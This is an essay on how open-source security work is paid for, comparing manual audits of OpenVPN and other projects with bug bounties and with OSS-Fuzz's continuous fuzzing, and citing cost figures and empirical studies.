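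Quarkslab's engineers found a way for anyone to shut down a server without logging in. OpenVPN's code contains assertions, checks on things the programmer believes must be true. If one is false, the program shuts itself down, which is safer than continuing in an unknown state. A large enough packet could make one of these assertions false. A second flaw of this kind required the attacker to log in first. Green's team had missed both, as The Register's *Good news, OpenVPN fans* (2017) pointed out, although they had reviewed the code that handles such packets.

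The two reports appeared on 11 May together with a corrected version, OpenVPN 2.4.2. Chen told Private Internet Access's customers in *OpenVPN 2.4.2 fixes critical issues discovered in OpenVPN audit reports* that this version had "passed not one but two recent security audits".

### What Vranken found

Guido Vranken, who had already found six flaws in OpenSSL, sent his first report to OpenVPN's developers the next day. On 21 June he announced four serious vulnerabilities, all present in the version that had supposedly passed audit. In *The OpenVPN post-audit bug bonanza*, Vranken (2017) wrote, "Nobody paid me to do this," though he invited donations. He told Threatpost that the work had taken a couple of weeks of his spare time (interview republished by Vulners).

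The worst flaw he found concerned certificates, the digital IDs that users present when they connect. An administrator can configure OpenVPN to take the user's name from a particular certificate field, and that field may have several entries. For each entry, OpenVPN uses OpenSSL to make a readable copy, reads the copy and then frees its memory.

OpenVPN did not check whether OpenSSL had succeeded. If the first copy succeeded and the second failed, OpenVPN still had the address of the first, whose memory it had already released. It would then read and release that memory again. This double free can corrupt the program's record of which memory is in use, which a skilled attacker can sometimes exploit to run their own code.

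The copying can fail when memory runs short, and a second mistake in the same function let attackers cause a shortage. After using the entries, OpenVPN released the list but not the entries on it. Each connection attempt therefore wasted a few bytes of memory, as Arch Linux's *CVE-2017-7512 log* explains. An attacker could connect repeatedly until the server ran out of memory, then try to trigger the double release.

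Nobody appears to have shown that this would work from start to finish. Vranken could not make OpenSSL's copying function fail even with extensive fuzzing, but called the full attack plausible. The attacker would also need a certificate that the server's administrator had approved. An attacker is unlikely to get one for a private server but could easily get one from a commercial service that approves customers automatically. Arch Linux's *CVE-2017-7521 log* rates the flaw high and describes it as a way to run code. *CVE-2017-7521* (2017), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates it medium, at 5.9 out of 10, and mentions only the danger that the server may stop working.

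All four vulnerabilities were in or close to code that the auditors had covered.

| What Vranken found | What an attacker could do | What the auditors had covered |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in reading certificates | Exhaust the server's memory, and perhaps run code | Green's team reviewed the setting involved and looked for double releases |
| A number from a proxy server that OpenVPN could misread as negative | Crash the user's program or steal the proxy password | Green's team reviewed this way of logging in to a proxy |
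| An assertion that a malformed packet could make false | Shut down the server | Quarkslab's engineers found two other assertions with this problem |
| An attempt to alter text in read-only memory | Crash servers that use mbed TLS, an alternative to OpenSSL | Both teams checked how OpenVPN used mbed TLS |

Quarkslab's *OpenVPN 2.4.0 Security Assessment* (2017) quotes a few lines of OpenVPN's code to criticise an obsolete workaround for an old OpenSSL bug. The engineers were focused on that problem and missed that the same lines contain one of the memory leaks Vranken reported. The code treats an empty piece of text as a failed copy, so OpenVPN never releases the memory that OpenSSL reserved for it.

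### Reading code and fuzzing it

Most of the flaws Vranken found came from fuzzing, and he used them to argue that funders should not commission manual audits of C code to find memory errors. He wrote that no human can keep track of everything that happens in long, deeply nested operations. A fuzzer can try enormous numbers of cases, and the project can rerun it on every new version, while a manual review covers only the version the reviewer read. He compared a manual hunt for memory errors to cleaning a car with a make-up brush. He thought funders should instead ask experts to find as many vulnerabilities as the money allows, by whatever method works best.

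But Quarkslab's engineers had used fuzzing too. They ran almost all their tests on a copy of OpenVPN built with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors, and fuzzed some functions with libFuzzer, but found nothing this way. They wrote that fuzzing could not be applied broadly because many of OpenVPN's functions depend on the state of the rest of the program and would need rewriting first. They also judged memory corruption unlikely and expected any remaining flaws to be logical or cryptographic errors.

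Vranken used the same two tools but did the rewriting. He changed the functions that read files and network traffic to take their data from the fuzzer. He stopped OpenVPN from running system commands during the tests and altered many assertions so that they no longer ended a test early. He then let the fuzzer call related functions in random order with random input. The difference between him and Quarkslab's engineers was therefore the work he put into preparing the code, and OSTIF could have paid for that work. ExpressVPN's *An interview with OSTIF, the team behind the OpenVPN audit* lists memory allocation errors among what the auditors were meant to look for.

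Supporters of manual review can reply that auditors find design and cryptographic errors that a fuzzer cannot recognise. Neither OSTIF nor the auditors seem to have answered Vranken directly, but their findings include good examples. Green's team examined an option that encrypts the messages used to set up a connection. Each message needs a different starting value, and OpenVPN derives a 128-bit one from the message's contents. If two messages share a value, an eavesdropper can learn something about both. For n messages under one key, the chance of a repeat is about n² ÷ 2^129. In its response to the audits, OpenVPN advised users to replace the key before sending 2^48 messages in either direction, which keeps the chance to about one in 8.6 billion. An ordinary fuzzer would miss a repeated value because it does not crash the program.

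The second shutdown flaw Quarkslab found would also have been very hard to detect by fuzzing, though a reader can see it in a few lines of code. It arose when a counter returned to zero after 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) packets. OpenVPN calculated that an attacker would have to make the server send at least 196 gigabytes of data to trigger it.

Vranken accepted much of this. He wanted people to check by hand the cryptography, the program logic, and what an eavesdropper could infer from the timing or size of messages. In *OpenVPN fuzzers released*, Vranken (2017) warned that his tools did not cover all the code and that more flaws might well remain. He and the auditors therefore disagreed less about what each method can find than about which should come first when money is short. For memory errors in C, his results are a strong reason to begin with fuzzing.

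A later audit supports the case for manual review. The security company SRLabs examined OpenVPN 2.7 over 16 weeks from October 2025, funded by the German government's Sovereign Technology Fund. The most serious of its 18 findings was a reversed condition in a single line. To reject forged packets early, the server compares an identifier in each packet with several acceptable values, and should let the packet through if the identifier matches any of them. Heuse explains in *OpenVPN 2.7 security audit* that the comparison function returns zero for a match, but the code treated any nonzero result as a match. OpenVPN therefore let a packet through if its identifier differed from at least one of the acceptable values.

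Suppose there are three acceptable values. A genuine packet matches one and differs from the other two, so the server accepts it. A forged packet differs from all three, so the server accepts that too. Users noticed nothing because their connections still worked. But an attacker could send forged packets until the server had used up its resources on connections that did not exist.

The mistake had been in the code since May 2022. OpenVPN reported that Trail of Bits audited it in 2023 and found no significant flaws "in the time provided". Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz had also tested the program for years. Heuse writes that SRLabs found most of its 18 issues by reading the code, and that automated tools do not reliably catch such logic errors. He works for a company that sells audits, but he also helps develop AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, so he has no obvious reason to underrate fuzzing.

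Even so, this was not a fair test of fuzzing. SRLabs' *OpenVPN v2.7 Security Audit* (2026) notes that some of OpenVPN's fuzzing programs no longer compiled and that the rest covered very little of the code. They did not cover packet processing, where the critical flaw lay. SRLabs repaired the old programs and wrote three new ones. OpenVPN's developers can keep using them to test future versions, which answers part of Vranken's complaint.

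### How far a missed flaw can be generalised

The flaws that Forshaw and Vranken found show that competent, paid reviewers can miss serious vulnerabilities in code they were asked to examine, but not how often this happens. Missing four flaws would be a poor result for Green's and Quarkslab's teams if there were five to find, but a very good one if there were 100.

The two audits of OpenVPN produced two CVEs and Vranken's work produced four, so the auditors found at most a third of the flaws in the code at the time that warranted a CVE. Any others would make their share smaller. But this count treats a remote shutdown the same as a flaw that might let an attacker run code, and it omits design weaknesses that received no CVE. It also covers only one program, which people remember because the auditors missed something.

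Comparing effort has the same problem. Vranken found four flaws in a couple of weeks, and Quarkslab found two in 50 working days. Quarkslab's auditors also had to examine parts of the program where there may have been little to find, and write up what they checked, while Vranken could follow whatever looked promising. Nobody knows how many other volunteers examined OpenVPN and gave up.

The two audits can be compared because the teams reviewed nearly the same code at about the same time. Both recommended removing the old OpenSSL workaround and some insecure settings. Judging by OpenVPN's replies to each finding, however, no coding mistake appears in both reports. The standard estimate of the total number of flaws requires dividing by the number that both teams found, so it can't be calculated here. Either OpenVPN contained many more mistakes than the two teams found, or the teams concentrated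 on different parts of it. Both possibilities are reasons for a funder to hire a second team with different skills, but neither establishes how often audits miss flaws. Measuring that would require paying for an equally thorough second review of many audited programs chosen at random, including those in which nobody had reported a missed flaw.

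## What audit programmes buy: records of cost and findings

Organisations that commission dozens of audits provide a broader sample than TrueCrypt and OpenVPN, and several publish what they spent and what the auditors found. These records show fairly well what an audit costs, but they show much less clearly how much safer the software became.

### How OSTIF runs an audit

OSTIF, the non-profit that arranged audits of OpenSSL, VeraCrypt and OpenVPN, has a staff of four and hires security firms to review the code. Its funders strongly influence which software gets audited. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, pays for audits of basic software that has too little support. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open projects for running programs across many servers, pays for audits of its own projects.

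OSTIF first settles what the auditors will examine, which may be only part of a program. In 2025, for example, two organisations paid for a review of Bitcoin Core, software that runs the Bitcoin network, and the auditors focused on how it exchanges data with other computers. OSTIF then scores candidate firms and picks a team. The auditors read and test the code, and often write fuzzing programs that the project can keep. Maintainers can fix the flaws in private, with the auditors' help if they need it. OSTIF mediates, follows up on the fixes and publishes the report.

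Maintainers and auditors don't always agree at first. Jordan Harband maintains nvm, a tool for JavaScript programmers that had never been audited before. He said that some of the auditors' warnings turned out not to be problems, while others mattered more than they first seemed to. The final list of findings therefore depends partly on discussion, which takes maintainers' time as well as auditors'.

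OSTIF's *2024*, a review of that year, reports more than 100 completed audits and nearly 16,000 hours of expert time since 2015. That is roughly 160 hours per audit, or four weeks' work for one person. OSTIF also says audit firms typically give it a 30–40% discount on labour, so a project that hired the same firm directly might pay considerably more.

### The price of a finding

OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* records 24 published audits and 231 findings with some effect on security. The auditors rated 16 of them critical or high, 34 medium, and 181 low or informational. Maintainers fixed all the critical, high, and medium findings and 80% of the rest. The year's work cost $2.8 million, including 13% for OSTIF's overhead.

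OSTIF reports that its audits for the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024–2025 produced 66 findings at a cost of $642,000. It lists nine audits, some of which covered two related projects. OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* gives 112 findings from eight published audits, for "$500,000+". The cost per finding was therefore about $9,700 for the Sovereign Tech Agency audits and about $4,500 or more for the CNCF audits.

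| | OSTIF, all work in 2025 | Sovereign Tech Agency, 2024–2025 | CNCF, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published audits | 24 | 9 | 8 |
| Findings | 231 | 66 | 112 |
| Findings rated medium or above | 50 | 27 | 38 |
| Cost | $2.8 million | $642,000 | over $500,000 |
| Cost per audit | $117,000 | $71,000 | $63,000 |
| Cost per finding | $12,100 | $9,700 | $4,500 |
| Cost per finding rated medium or above | $56,000 | $23,800 | $13,200 |

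The columns overlap, so adding them together would count some audits twice. OSTIF managed the audits in all three, and its 2025 total includes its work for the other two organisations. The agency and CNCF columns together contain 19 critical or high findings, three more than OSTIF reports for all the audits it published in 2025, but the agency's record also covers 2024 and CNCF's includes an audit published in December 2024.

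The figure for OSTIF's cost per audit is probably too high, because the $2.8 million also paid for unfinished work. OSTIF had 25 engagements under way in January 2026. Dividing the $2.8 million by the 49 projects that OSTIF says benefited from direct review in 2025 gives about $57,000 each, which is probably too low for a complete audit because some of those reviews still had costs to come.

CNCF's totals of 112 findings, 13 of them rated critical or high, exceed the results OSTIF lists for the eight audits, which come to about 72 findings, seven of them critical or high. CNCF's totals may include audits that OSTIF had not yet published. With 72 findings, the average cost per finding rises from about $4,500 to $6,900.

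Some audit findings were also already known. One of the agency's nine audits covered LLVM, a set of tools that turns source code into running programs. The auditors fixed 11 security issues that Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz had already reported. Eight were memory errors, and the agency reaches its total of 21 medium findings only by counting those eight. Without them, the agency paid about $33,800 for each new finding of medium severity or above.

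The LLVM audit was still useful to the agency because the auditors repaired the project's fuzzing, which had stopped working, and increased the code it covered from 1.1 million lines to 2.4 million. In the audit of Jackson, a family of libraries for reading and writing data, the auditors wrote 26 new fuzzing programs and supplied patches for 14 of the 19 issues they found. The cost per finding includes all this work, so it overstates what the agency paid just to find the issues.

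The average cost of a finding depends heavily on what is counted. OSTIF estimates that in 2024 it spent an average of $3,700 for each flaw found and fixed "and implemented tool". It spent $1.85 million that year, so it must have counted about 500 flaws and tools.

OSTIF compares the $3,700 with $4.88 million, IBM's figure for the cost of a typical data breach. On those numbers, the spending would pay for itself if one item in about 1,300 prevented such a breach. At the agency's $23,800 for a finding of medium severity or above, one finding in 205 would have to prevent one. Neither is a demanding standard for software that thousands of organisations use. But an audit prevents a breach only if attackers would have exploited the flaw before anyone else found and fixed it, and OSTIF has no estimate of how often that is true.

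### Mozilla's fund

Mozilla opened its Secure Open Source fund in 2016 with $500,000, according to Softpedia's *Mozilla Foundation starts new SOS Fund for FOSS projects*. Mozilla promised in *Help Make Open Source Secure* to pay security firms for audits, help maintainers make the fixes, and then pay someone to verify them. Mozilla's *MOSS/Secure Open Source/Completed* lists 21 audits up to 2019 but gives no costs. Auditors graded the findings in 20 of the audits, which total 203, including seven critical, 16 high and 52 medium.

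Cost per finding may understate the value of some of those audits. Three testers spent 11 days on chrony, which keeps computer clocks accurate, found two low-severity problems, and concluded that the program was robust. For someone deciding whether to rely on chrony, that conclusion may be worth as much as a long list of flaws in a worse program. In the audit of libjpeg-turbo, a library for JPEG images, two of the medium-severity findings turned out to be problems in the JPEG standard itself, and investigators reproduced them in several other programs.

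A short list of findings can also mean that the auditor missed problems. Mozilla paid for two audits of oauth2-server, a program that controls which applications may use a person's account. An independent auditor finished the first in January 2017 and reported one low-severity problem. A security firm began the second that September and reported seven problems, one of them high-severity. The second audit gave reason not to treat the first result as proof of safety, although the code may have changed in between and Mozilla does not say how long either auditor spent.

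Jayasuriya and Gonzalez (2022) evaluated Mozilla's open-source funding and found that the audit fund had pioneered a model that other funders used successfully. They also found that Mozilla had never given the fund the staff or structure to become a professional programme. They wrote that the fund would need more of both "if we want to see impact".

### The European Commission's switch to bounties

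The European Commission began with commissioned reviews and then abandoned them. Its EU-FOSSA pilot, a response to Heartbleed, had a budget of €1 million, according to TechRadar's *EU to fund bug bounty program for top open-source software*. That budget also paid for an inventory of the software the Commission used, so the €1 million is not the cost of the reviews alone. Officials chose two programs to review using that inventory and a public survey that drew almost 3,300 answers.

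According to the European Commission's *Project-End Report* (2016), reviewers examined about 61,000 lines of the Apache web server and a supporting library, roughly a fifth of the code, and reported seven findings, all low-severity or informational. They also read all of KeePass, a password manager with roughly 85,000 lines of code, and reported 14 findings, none of high or critical severity. The Apache Software Foundation said the first draft of the report on its server contained many false positives, and that its developers had to work with the contractor to improve it. The Commission's survey had favoured a project with a large community, but the Commission later suggested considering community size when choosing what to audit, because large communities may already have their own reviews.

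For the second phase, officials tried a bounty on the media player VLC. Hunters found six bugs in six weeks, which officials considered a great success compared with code reviews. The officials ran 15 bounties and cancelled the planned reviews. The European Commission's *EU-FOSSA 2 WP5 D5.1 Final Report, Lessons Learned, and Outlook for Continuation* (2020) records 633 reports. The projects accepted 195 of them, including 26 rated critical or high.

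The rewards came to €200,870, or about €1,030 for each of the 195 accepted reports. The Commission allocated €1.16 million to this part of the programme, or about €5,900 per accepted report, but that sum also covered three hackathons and security work on Drupal, a system for building websites. Neither per-report figure includes the time volunteers spent triaging the 438 reports they did not accept. The Commission had hoped more than half the reports would be valid, but only 31% were. It then said that the target had been unrealistic and that the bounties were highly successful.

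The bounties may well have been good value, but the Commission never compared the two methods on the same code. Two of its contractors also warned that bounty hunters prefer complete applications and have little interest in libraries. OpenSSL, which prompted the programme, is a library. A funder that relied only on bounties could therefore leave some of the most important code with the fewest reviewers.

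### Alpha-Omega's preference for staff

Microsoft, Google and Amazon fund Alpha-Omega, which is associated with OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Alpha-Omega gave $4.55 million in grants in 2024. Security staff who stay with a project received 63% of the money, while audits and fixes received 14%, or $626,500.

Alpha-Omega's leaders believe that giving the right person responsibility for security brings the largest and most durable return. OpenSSL's experience with paid developers supports this view. Nagle and colleagues' doubts about paying existing contributors apply less to Alpha-Omega because it often pays for a dedicated post. Its evidence comes mainly from the experience of its own staff and the organisations it supports, which naturally welcome the funding.

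The audits it paid for found serious flaws. A $137,500 grant to FreeBSD, an operating system, covered an audit of two components and a review of how the project develops its code. The auditors found that an attacker inside a virtual machine, which should be isolated, could take control of the computer running it. Another audit found 33 issues in RubyGems.org, which distributes code to Ruby programmers, but only one was high severity and seven were medium.

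Alpha-Omega also paid for quick scans of more than 9,000 software packages. The company that did the work reported 75 bugs, 30 of them serious. Alpha-Omega concluded that open-source projects are "remarkably secure". The scans looked for the most common vulnerabilities, so they are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Spending then rose. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives $5.8 million for 14 projects and more than 60 "audits and engagements", which OpenSSF later credited to Alpha-Omega. An engagement need not be an audit, so these figures do not give a price for either. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a further $12.5 million, some of it from AI companies.

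### Do audited projects become safer?

Nearly all these figures come from organisations that paid for or arranged the work and have an interest in good results. Alpha-Omega reports a consensus among its staff and grant recipients that they should market their impact more so that funding can grow. This interest doesn't make the figures false, and Alpha-Omega also admits that it failed to spread good security practices widely, while the evaluation of Mozilla's fund was quite critical. But the organisations choose what to count, and auditors rate the severity of their own findings.

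Funders also choose projects for reasons that affect the results. Mozilla's *MOSS/Secure Open Source* lists the questions Mozilla considered, including how widely people used the software, whether it had already had an audit, and whether its maintainers wanted the help. Maintainers who welcome an audit might have improved their code anyway, which would make audits look more effective than they are. Choosing software because it is exposed to attack makes audits look less effective, since attackers and researchers will keep finding flaws in it.

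CNCF's audit figures can easily mislead. About 28% of findings were critical or high severity between 2021 and 2024, compared with 12% in 2025. Its projects may have become safer, but the auditors examined different projects each year, so the mix may also have changed. Many projects may have prepared for their audits too, because CNCF requires a successful audit before it gives a project "Graduated" status, its highest rank.

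None of these programmes' reports compares later flaws in audited projects with those in similar unaudited projects. Alpha-Omega came closest to planning a test. One of its 2025 goals was to confirm that each project was making progress, partly through "initial and/or follow-on assessments". These assessments could show whether a project had improved, but not whether the grant caused the improvement.

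A funder could test whether audits work by choosing projects at random. For example, if it had 40 suitable projects and enough money to audit 20, it could pick the 20 at random, then hire a second team two years later to spend equal time reviewing each of the 40. If the audits had worked, the second team should find fewer serious flaws in the audited projects. Alpha-Omega says it knows of no good way to rank the most critical projects against one another, so choosing among them at random would be little worse than trying to pick the most critical ones.

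At the Sovereign Tech Agency's average price, those 60 audits would cost about $4.3 million, nearly as much as all of Alpha-Omega's grants in 2024. Even then, chance differences between projects could easily keep the trial from detecting a modest benefit, since the number of findings rated medium or above ranged from zero to eight across the agency's nine audits.

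## OSS-Fuzz: automated testing paid for by Google

One advantage Vranken saw in fuzzing was that a project can repeat it on every new version. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in December 2016, does this for more than 1,300 open-source projects, usually every day. Most of its bug reports eventually become public, so researchers have measured its results much more closely than those of audits.

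### How a fuzzer finds a memory error

In the early 1990s Miller and colleagues fed random text to 88 programs and more than 24% of them crashed, as Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Raise or Check?*. Purely random input seldom gets far, because most programs reject it at the first check. Modern fuzzers therefore keep track of coverage, meaning which parts of the code each input causes to run. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the method roughly as follows:

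1. Start with a pool of sample inputs and record which code they reach.
2. Pick an input from the pool and change it slightly.
3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. If the program fails, report the failure and the input that caused it.
5. If it doesn't fail but reaches code that no earlier input reached, add the changed input to the pool.
6. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.

The fuzzer produces only strings of bytes, so somebody has to write a small test program, called a fuzz target or harness, that passes those bytes to the code in a form it can use. For an image library, the program might pass them to the function that opens images.

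Suppose such a library reads files that begin with the letters PIC, followed by one byte giving the length of a caption and then the caption. The library checks the letters one at a time. It then copies as many bytes as the length byte specifies without checking how many the file contains, which is the same mistake that caused Heartbleed.

The fuzzer starts with a file of eight zero bytes and, at each attempt, replaces one randomly chosen byte with a random value. About one attempt in 2,048 (8 × 256) puts a P in the first position. That file passes the library's first check and causes new code to run, so the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it. If the fuzzer always works from the newest file it has kept, it needs about 6,100 attempts to get all three letters. A fuzzer that generated eight random bytes each time would need about 16.8 million.

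The file now has a length byte of zero and room for four bytes of caption. About one attempt in eight will produce a length above four, which makes the library read past the end of the file. Even then, the library might copy whatever came next in memory and continue without crashing, and the fuzzer would not detect the error.

Developers make such errors visible by building the program with sanitizers, which add checks that run along with it. AddressSanitizer, for example, puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program if it touches one. Other sanitizers catch the use of uninitialized memory, or calculations whose result the programming language does not define.

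### What Google pays for

Google developed OSS-Fuzz with the community around the Core Infrastructure Initiative, the fund that companies set up after Heartbleed. According to Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), a project could join if it had many users or was critical to the world's computing infrastructure.

The project's developers or outside contributors write the test programs and the instructions for building the software. Google's computers then build the latest version, by default once a day, and fuzz it. When a test fails, the system checks that the bug is new and trims the input to a smaller one that still causes the failure. It also looks for the change that introduced the bug by testing a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeatedly halving the gap. Searching 1,000 versions this way takes about ten tests.

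The maintainers receive a private report. Once they have fixed the bug, the system repeats the test to confirm the fix. According to Ding and Le Goues, a report becomes public 30 days after the fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first. In an early trial, the fuzzer found a memory error in FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices, within hours of the change that caused it. The whole process took less than a day.

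Google resembles the large bank in the free-rider example, but its computers can't help a project unless somebody writes the test programs and fixes the bugs. In *OSS-Fuzz*, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that this was often a lot of work for people who might be doing it in their spare time. Google offered $1,000 to eligible projects that joined and up to $20,000 to those that met every standard. Up to $5,000 of that was for efficient test programs that reached more than 80% of the code.

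Google (2018) described the rewards as a way to offset the cost of setting up fuzzing, but they covered only part of it. Google's *Taking the next step* (2023) reports that the programme had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors in about five years, and raised the maximum for a project to $30,000. The $600,000 is about $700 for each of the 850 projects then enrolled, enough for less than three hours of work at the OpenSSL team's old consulting rate.

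Much of the labour therefore came from people whom Google's rewards did not pay, though employers paid some of them. Ecosyste.ms' *pysecsan* lists 1,055 contributors to OSS-Fuzz's own code and build instructions. One of the most active is Guido Vranken, who fuzzed OpenVPN without pay and has made 253 changes to OSS-Fuzz.

Google does not appear to have published OSS-Fuzz's computing costs, so outsiders can't calculate a price per flaw to compare with an audit's.

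### What the totals count

| | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May 2017** | 47 | 264 potential | over 1,000 |
| **February 2023** | 850 | over 8,800 | 28,000 |
| **August 2023** | 1,000 | over 10,000 | 36,000 |
| **May 2025** | 1,000 | over 13,000 | 50,000 |

The 2017 row covers everything OSS-Fuzz had found and counts vulnerabilities among the bugs. The later rows cover what it had helped to fix, and seem to count vulnerabilities separately. The latest totals, from May 2025, are on the project's home page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. Kato and colleagues count 1,320 projects in August 2025, but Google seems not to have published newer totals for flaws. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) still gave those May figures in February 2026. That July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) wrote only of "tens of thousands of bugs" in *From Finding to Fixing*.

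OSS-Fuzz labels bugs as security-related automatically, and a labelled bug may not be exploitable in practice, so these 13,000 vulnerabilities are not equivalent to 13,000 CVEs. Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects, reported between 2016 and 2020. About 52% were of types that mainly make a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Another 14% could expose the contents of memory, and 2% involved writing past the end of a block of memory, which is often the most dangerous type.

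Only 98 of the 23,907 bugs had a CVE record that linked to the OSS-Fuzz report. Some records may lack the link, but Ding and Le Goues still thought developers were requesting far too few CVEs. If they are right, security tools that rely on CVEs miss most of the serious flaws OSS-Fuzz has found, and users of old versions may not realise they need to update.

### How long bugs last

Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz took a median of 5 days to detect a bug and maintainers took a median of 5.3 days to fix it. Of the bugs that maintainers fixed, 90% were fixed within 90 days. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) covered 44,102 reports from 562 projects, and its result looks very different. The median bug had been in the code for 324 days when it was fixed.

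The two teams measured from different starting points. Ding and Le Goues relied on OSS-Fuzz's search for the version in which a test began to fail, so their figure of 5 days mostly measures how fast a running fuzzer catches a new mistake. Keller and colleagues traced the repaired lines of about 8,000 bugs back to the change that had probably introduced each bug. About 47% of these bugs were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz.

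Maintainers usually wrote a fix within two days of OSS-Fuzz reporting a bug, according to Keller and colleagues, so nearly all of the 324 days passed before anyone knew about the bug. This is good evidence that paying for the search was worthwhile, at least for bugs that maintainers were willing to fix. But the two-day figure leaves out bugs they never fixed, and Ding and Le Goues found that 22% of the bugs in their sample were still unfixed.

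Keller and colleagues compare the 324 days with 438 days in an earlier study of vulnerabilities in general, and suggest that OSS-Fuzz has shortened the lifespan of bugs. The comparison is weak because the two studies covered different projects and kinds of bug. New reports fell over time in 94.6% of projects, but in only 51.9% once the researchers excluded bugs that predated enrolment. Most of the decline probably came from clearing a backlog rather than from developers making fewer mistakes.

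### Coverage and discovery

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, followed 878 projects through about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions. They report that 36% of the projects found a bug in their first session and 20% in their second. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and then settled at around 2.2%. At one session a day, the average project would still find a bug on about eight days a year. A short fuzzing campaign would therefore catch many of the old bugs but miss the later ones that continued fuzzing would find.

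They also tested whether fuzzers reach more of the code over time. Median coverage across all the projects rose with the number of sessions, with a correlation of 0.962 out of a maximum of 1. Within individual projects, however, the median correlation was only 0.006, so the typical project showed no consistent trend. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, coverage fell steadily because the code grew while the number of lines the fuzzers reached stayed almost the same.

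Part of the overall rise may come from the changing mix of projects. Only projects that joined early have had 2,000 sessions, and they may have had better test programs from the start. The figures for individual projects are therefore a better guide for maintainers, who should not expect coverage to improve unless somebody works on it.

Coverage changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of those that did not. Shirai and colleagues suggest that large changes to the code explain many of the drops in coverage. New code often contains new bugs, so a change in coverage may just indicate that developers recently changed the code.

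Kato and colleagues tried to use such signs to predict when extra fuzzing would be worthwhile. In 15 projects, developers had introduced a vulnerability on about 2.3% of days. Given one such day and one safe day, the best prediction model picked out the dangerous one 74% of the time. The most useful clue was how much of the newly changed code the fuzzers had reached. In a simulation, the best strategy needed about 92 extra sessions for each vulnerability it caught, compared with 172 for a simpler rule. More fuzzing still finds more flaws, but the computing is expensive to run everywhere.

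### Why GStreamer still had 29 flaws

GStreamer is software that plays audio and video on many Linux desktops. On Ubuntu, opening a folder of videos can run it, because it makes the thumbnails. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years by December 2024, when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, which looks for flaws in open-source code, found 29 vulnerabilities in it. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* lists them, including one in which the program reads memory it has already released.

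The researcher's later account, GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, blames a lack of test programs. GStreamer had two, which together reached around 19% of the code, while OpenSSL had 139. The account does not give the number of the 29 flaws that were in code the fuzzers never reached, but more computing from Google could not have found those. The researcher's work was also volunteer review for GStreamer, since GitHub paid for it.

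The same researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library for an old document format. Ubuntu's document viewer used this library by default, and a colleague showed that an attacker could take over a computer if the victim opened a malicious file. OSS-Fuzz was testing Poppler, the library that the viewer used for PDF files, with 16 test programs and about 60% coverage, but nobody had added DjVuLibre. This illustrates Varian's case in which a system is only as reliable as its least-tested part.

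Projects can also lose their testing without noticing. Kato and colleagues cite a study in which about 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz builds failed. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) explains that after a failed build, developers get no results from newly built test programs. GitHub's researcher warns that some maintainers treat enrolment as a formality and then feel "protected by Google", even if their project no longer builds.

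Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025) reported more reassuring results for test programs that still built. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* covered 342 C and C++ projects over eight years, and average coverage declined only slightly when nobody updated the test programs. But about 5% lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. Curl's maintainers learned from a 2024 security review that they had drastically reduced their fuzzing coverage by accident. SRLabs found similar neglect at OpenVPN.

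Görz and colleagues also point out that OSS-Fuzz calculates coverage as a share of the code that the test programs could reach, which may be less than the whole project. A project with 90% coverage may therefore have large parts that no fuzzer runs.

### Flaws in code that fuzzers do run

Running a line of code does not test it with every value it might receive. GitHub's researcher gives the example of a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number chosen by the visitor, so it crashes only if the visitor chooses 4,312. A fuzzer ran the calculation 1,910 times without finding the problem, even though it had fully covered that line.

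Some flaws need more data or time than a fuzzer allows. One in libxml2, a library for reading structured text, requires an input larger than 2 gigabytes, while a common fuzzer limits inputs to 1 megabyte by default. Another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers typically spend a few milliseconds on each input because they rely on trying so many.

Logic errors, such as the reversed condition that let forged packets through in OpenVPN, are even harder for fuzzing to find, because the program gives a wrong answer without crashing. Developers can sometimes get around this by writing a test program that checks the answers. It might do the same calculation in two ways and deliberately crash if the results differ. Chang and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz found an arithmetic error in OpenSSL, which had mishandled a carried digit. But somebody has to think of the rule the program should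 follow, and a rule about who may see a user's private photographs, for example, requires understanding what the software is for.

Keller and colleagues tried to measure how well the bugs found by fuzzing match the vulnerabilities that projects suffer from. In projects with suitable CVE records, only 9.2% of the bugs fuzzing found were of the same type as one of the project's CVEs. They concluded that developers should not rely on fuzzing as their main defence. That advice is sensible, but the 9.2% is a poor measure of what fuzzing misses because it is a share of the fuzzer's bugs, not of the CVEs. Also, a fuzzer that caught every memory error before release would leave no CVEs of that type to match.

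### Test programs written by AI

Google began using AI models to write test programs for OSS-Fuzz in 2023, because the shortage of good ones limits what OSS-Fuzz can find. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes how the model drafts a test program, corrects it until it compiles, runs it and fixes obvious mistakes. It then runs the program for longer and examines any crashes to find their cause. Without this last step, maintainers could waste time on reports of crashes caused by mistakes in the test program itself.

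By November 2024, the AI-written programs had increased coverage in 272 projects by more than 370,000 lines in total. In the most extreme case, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The programs also found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

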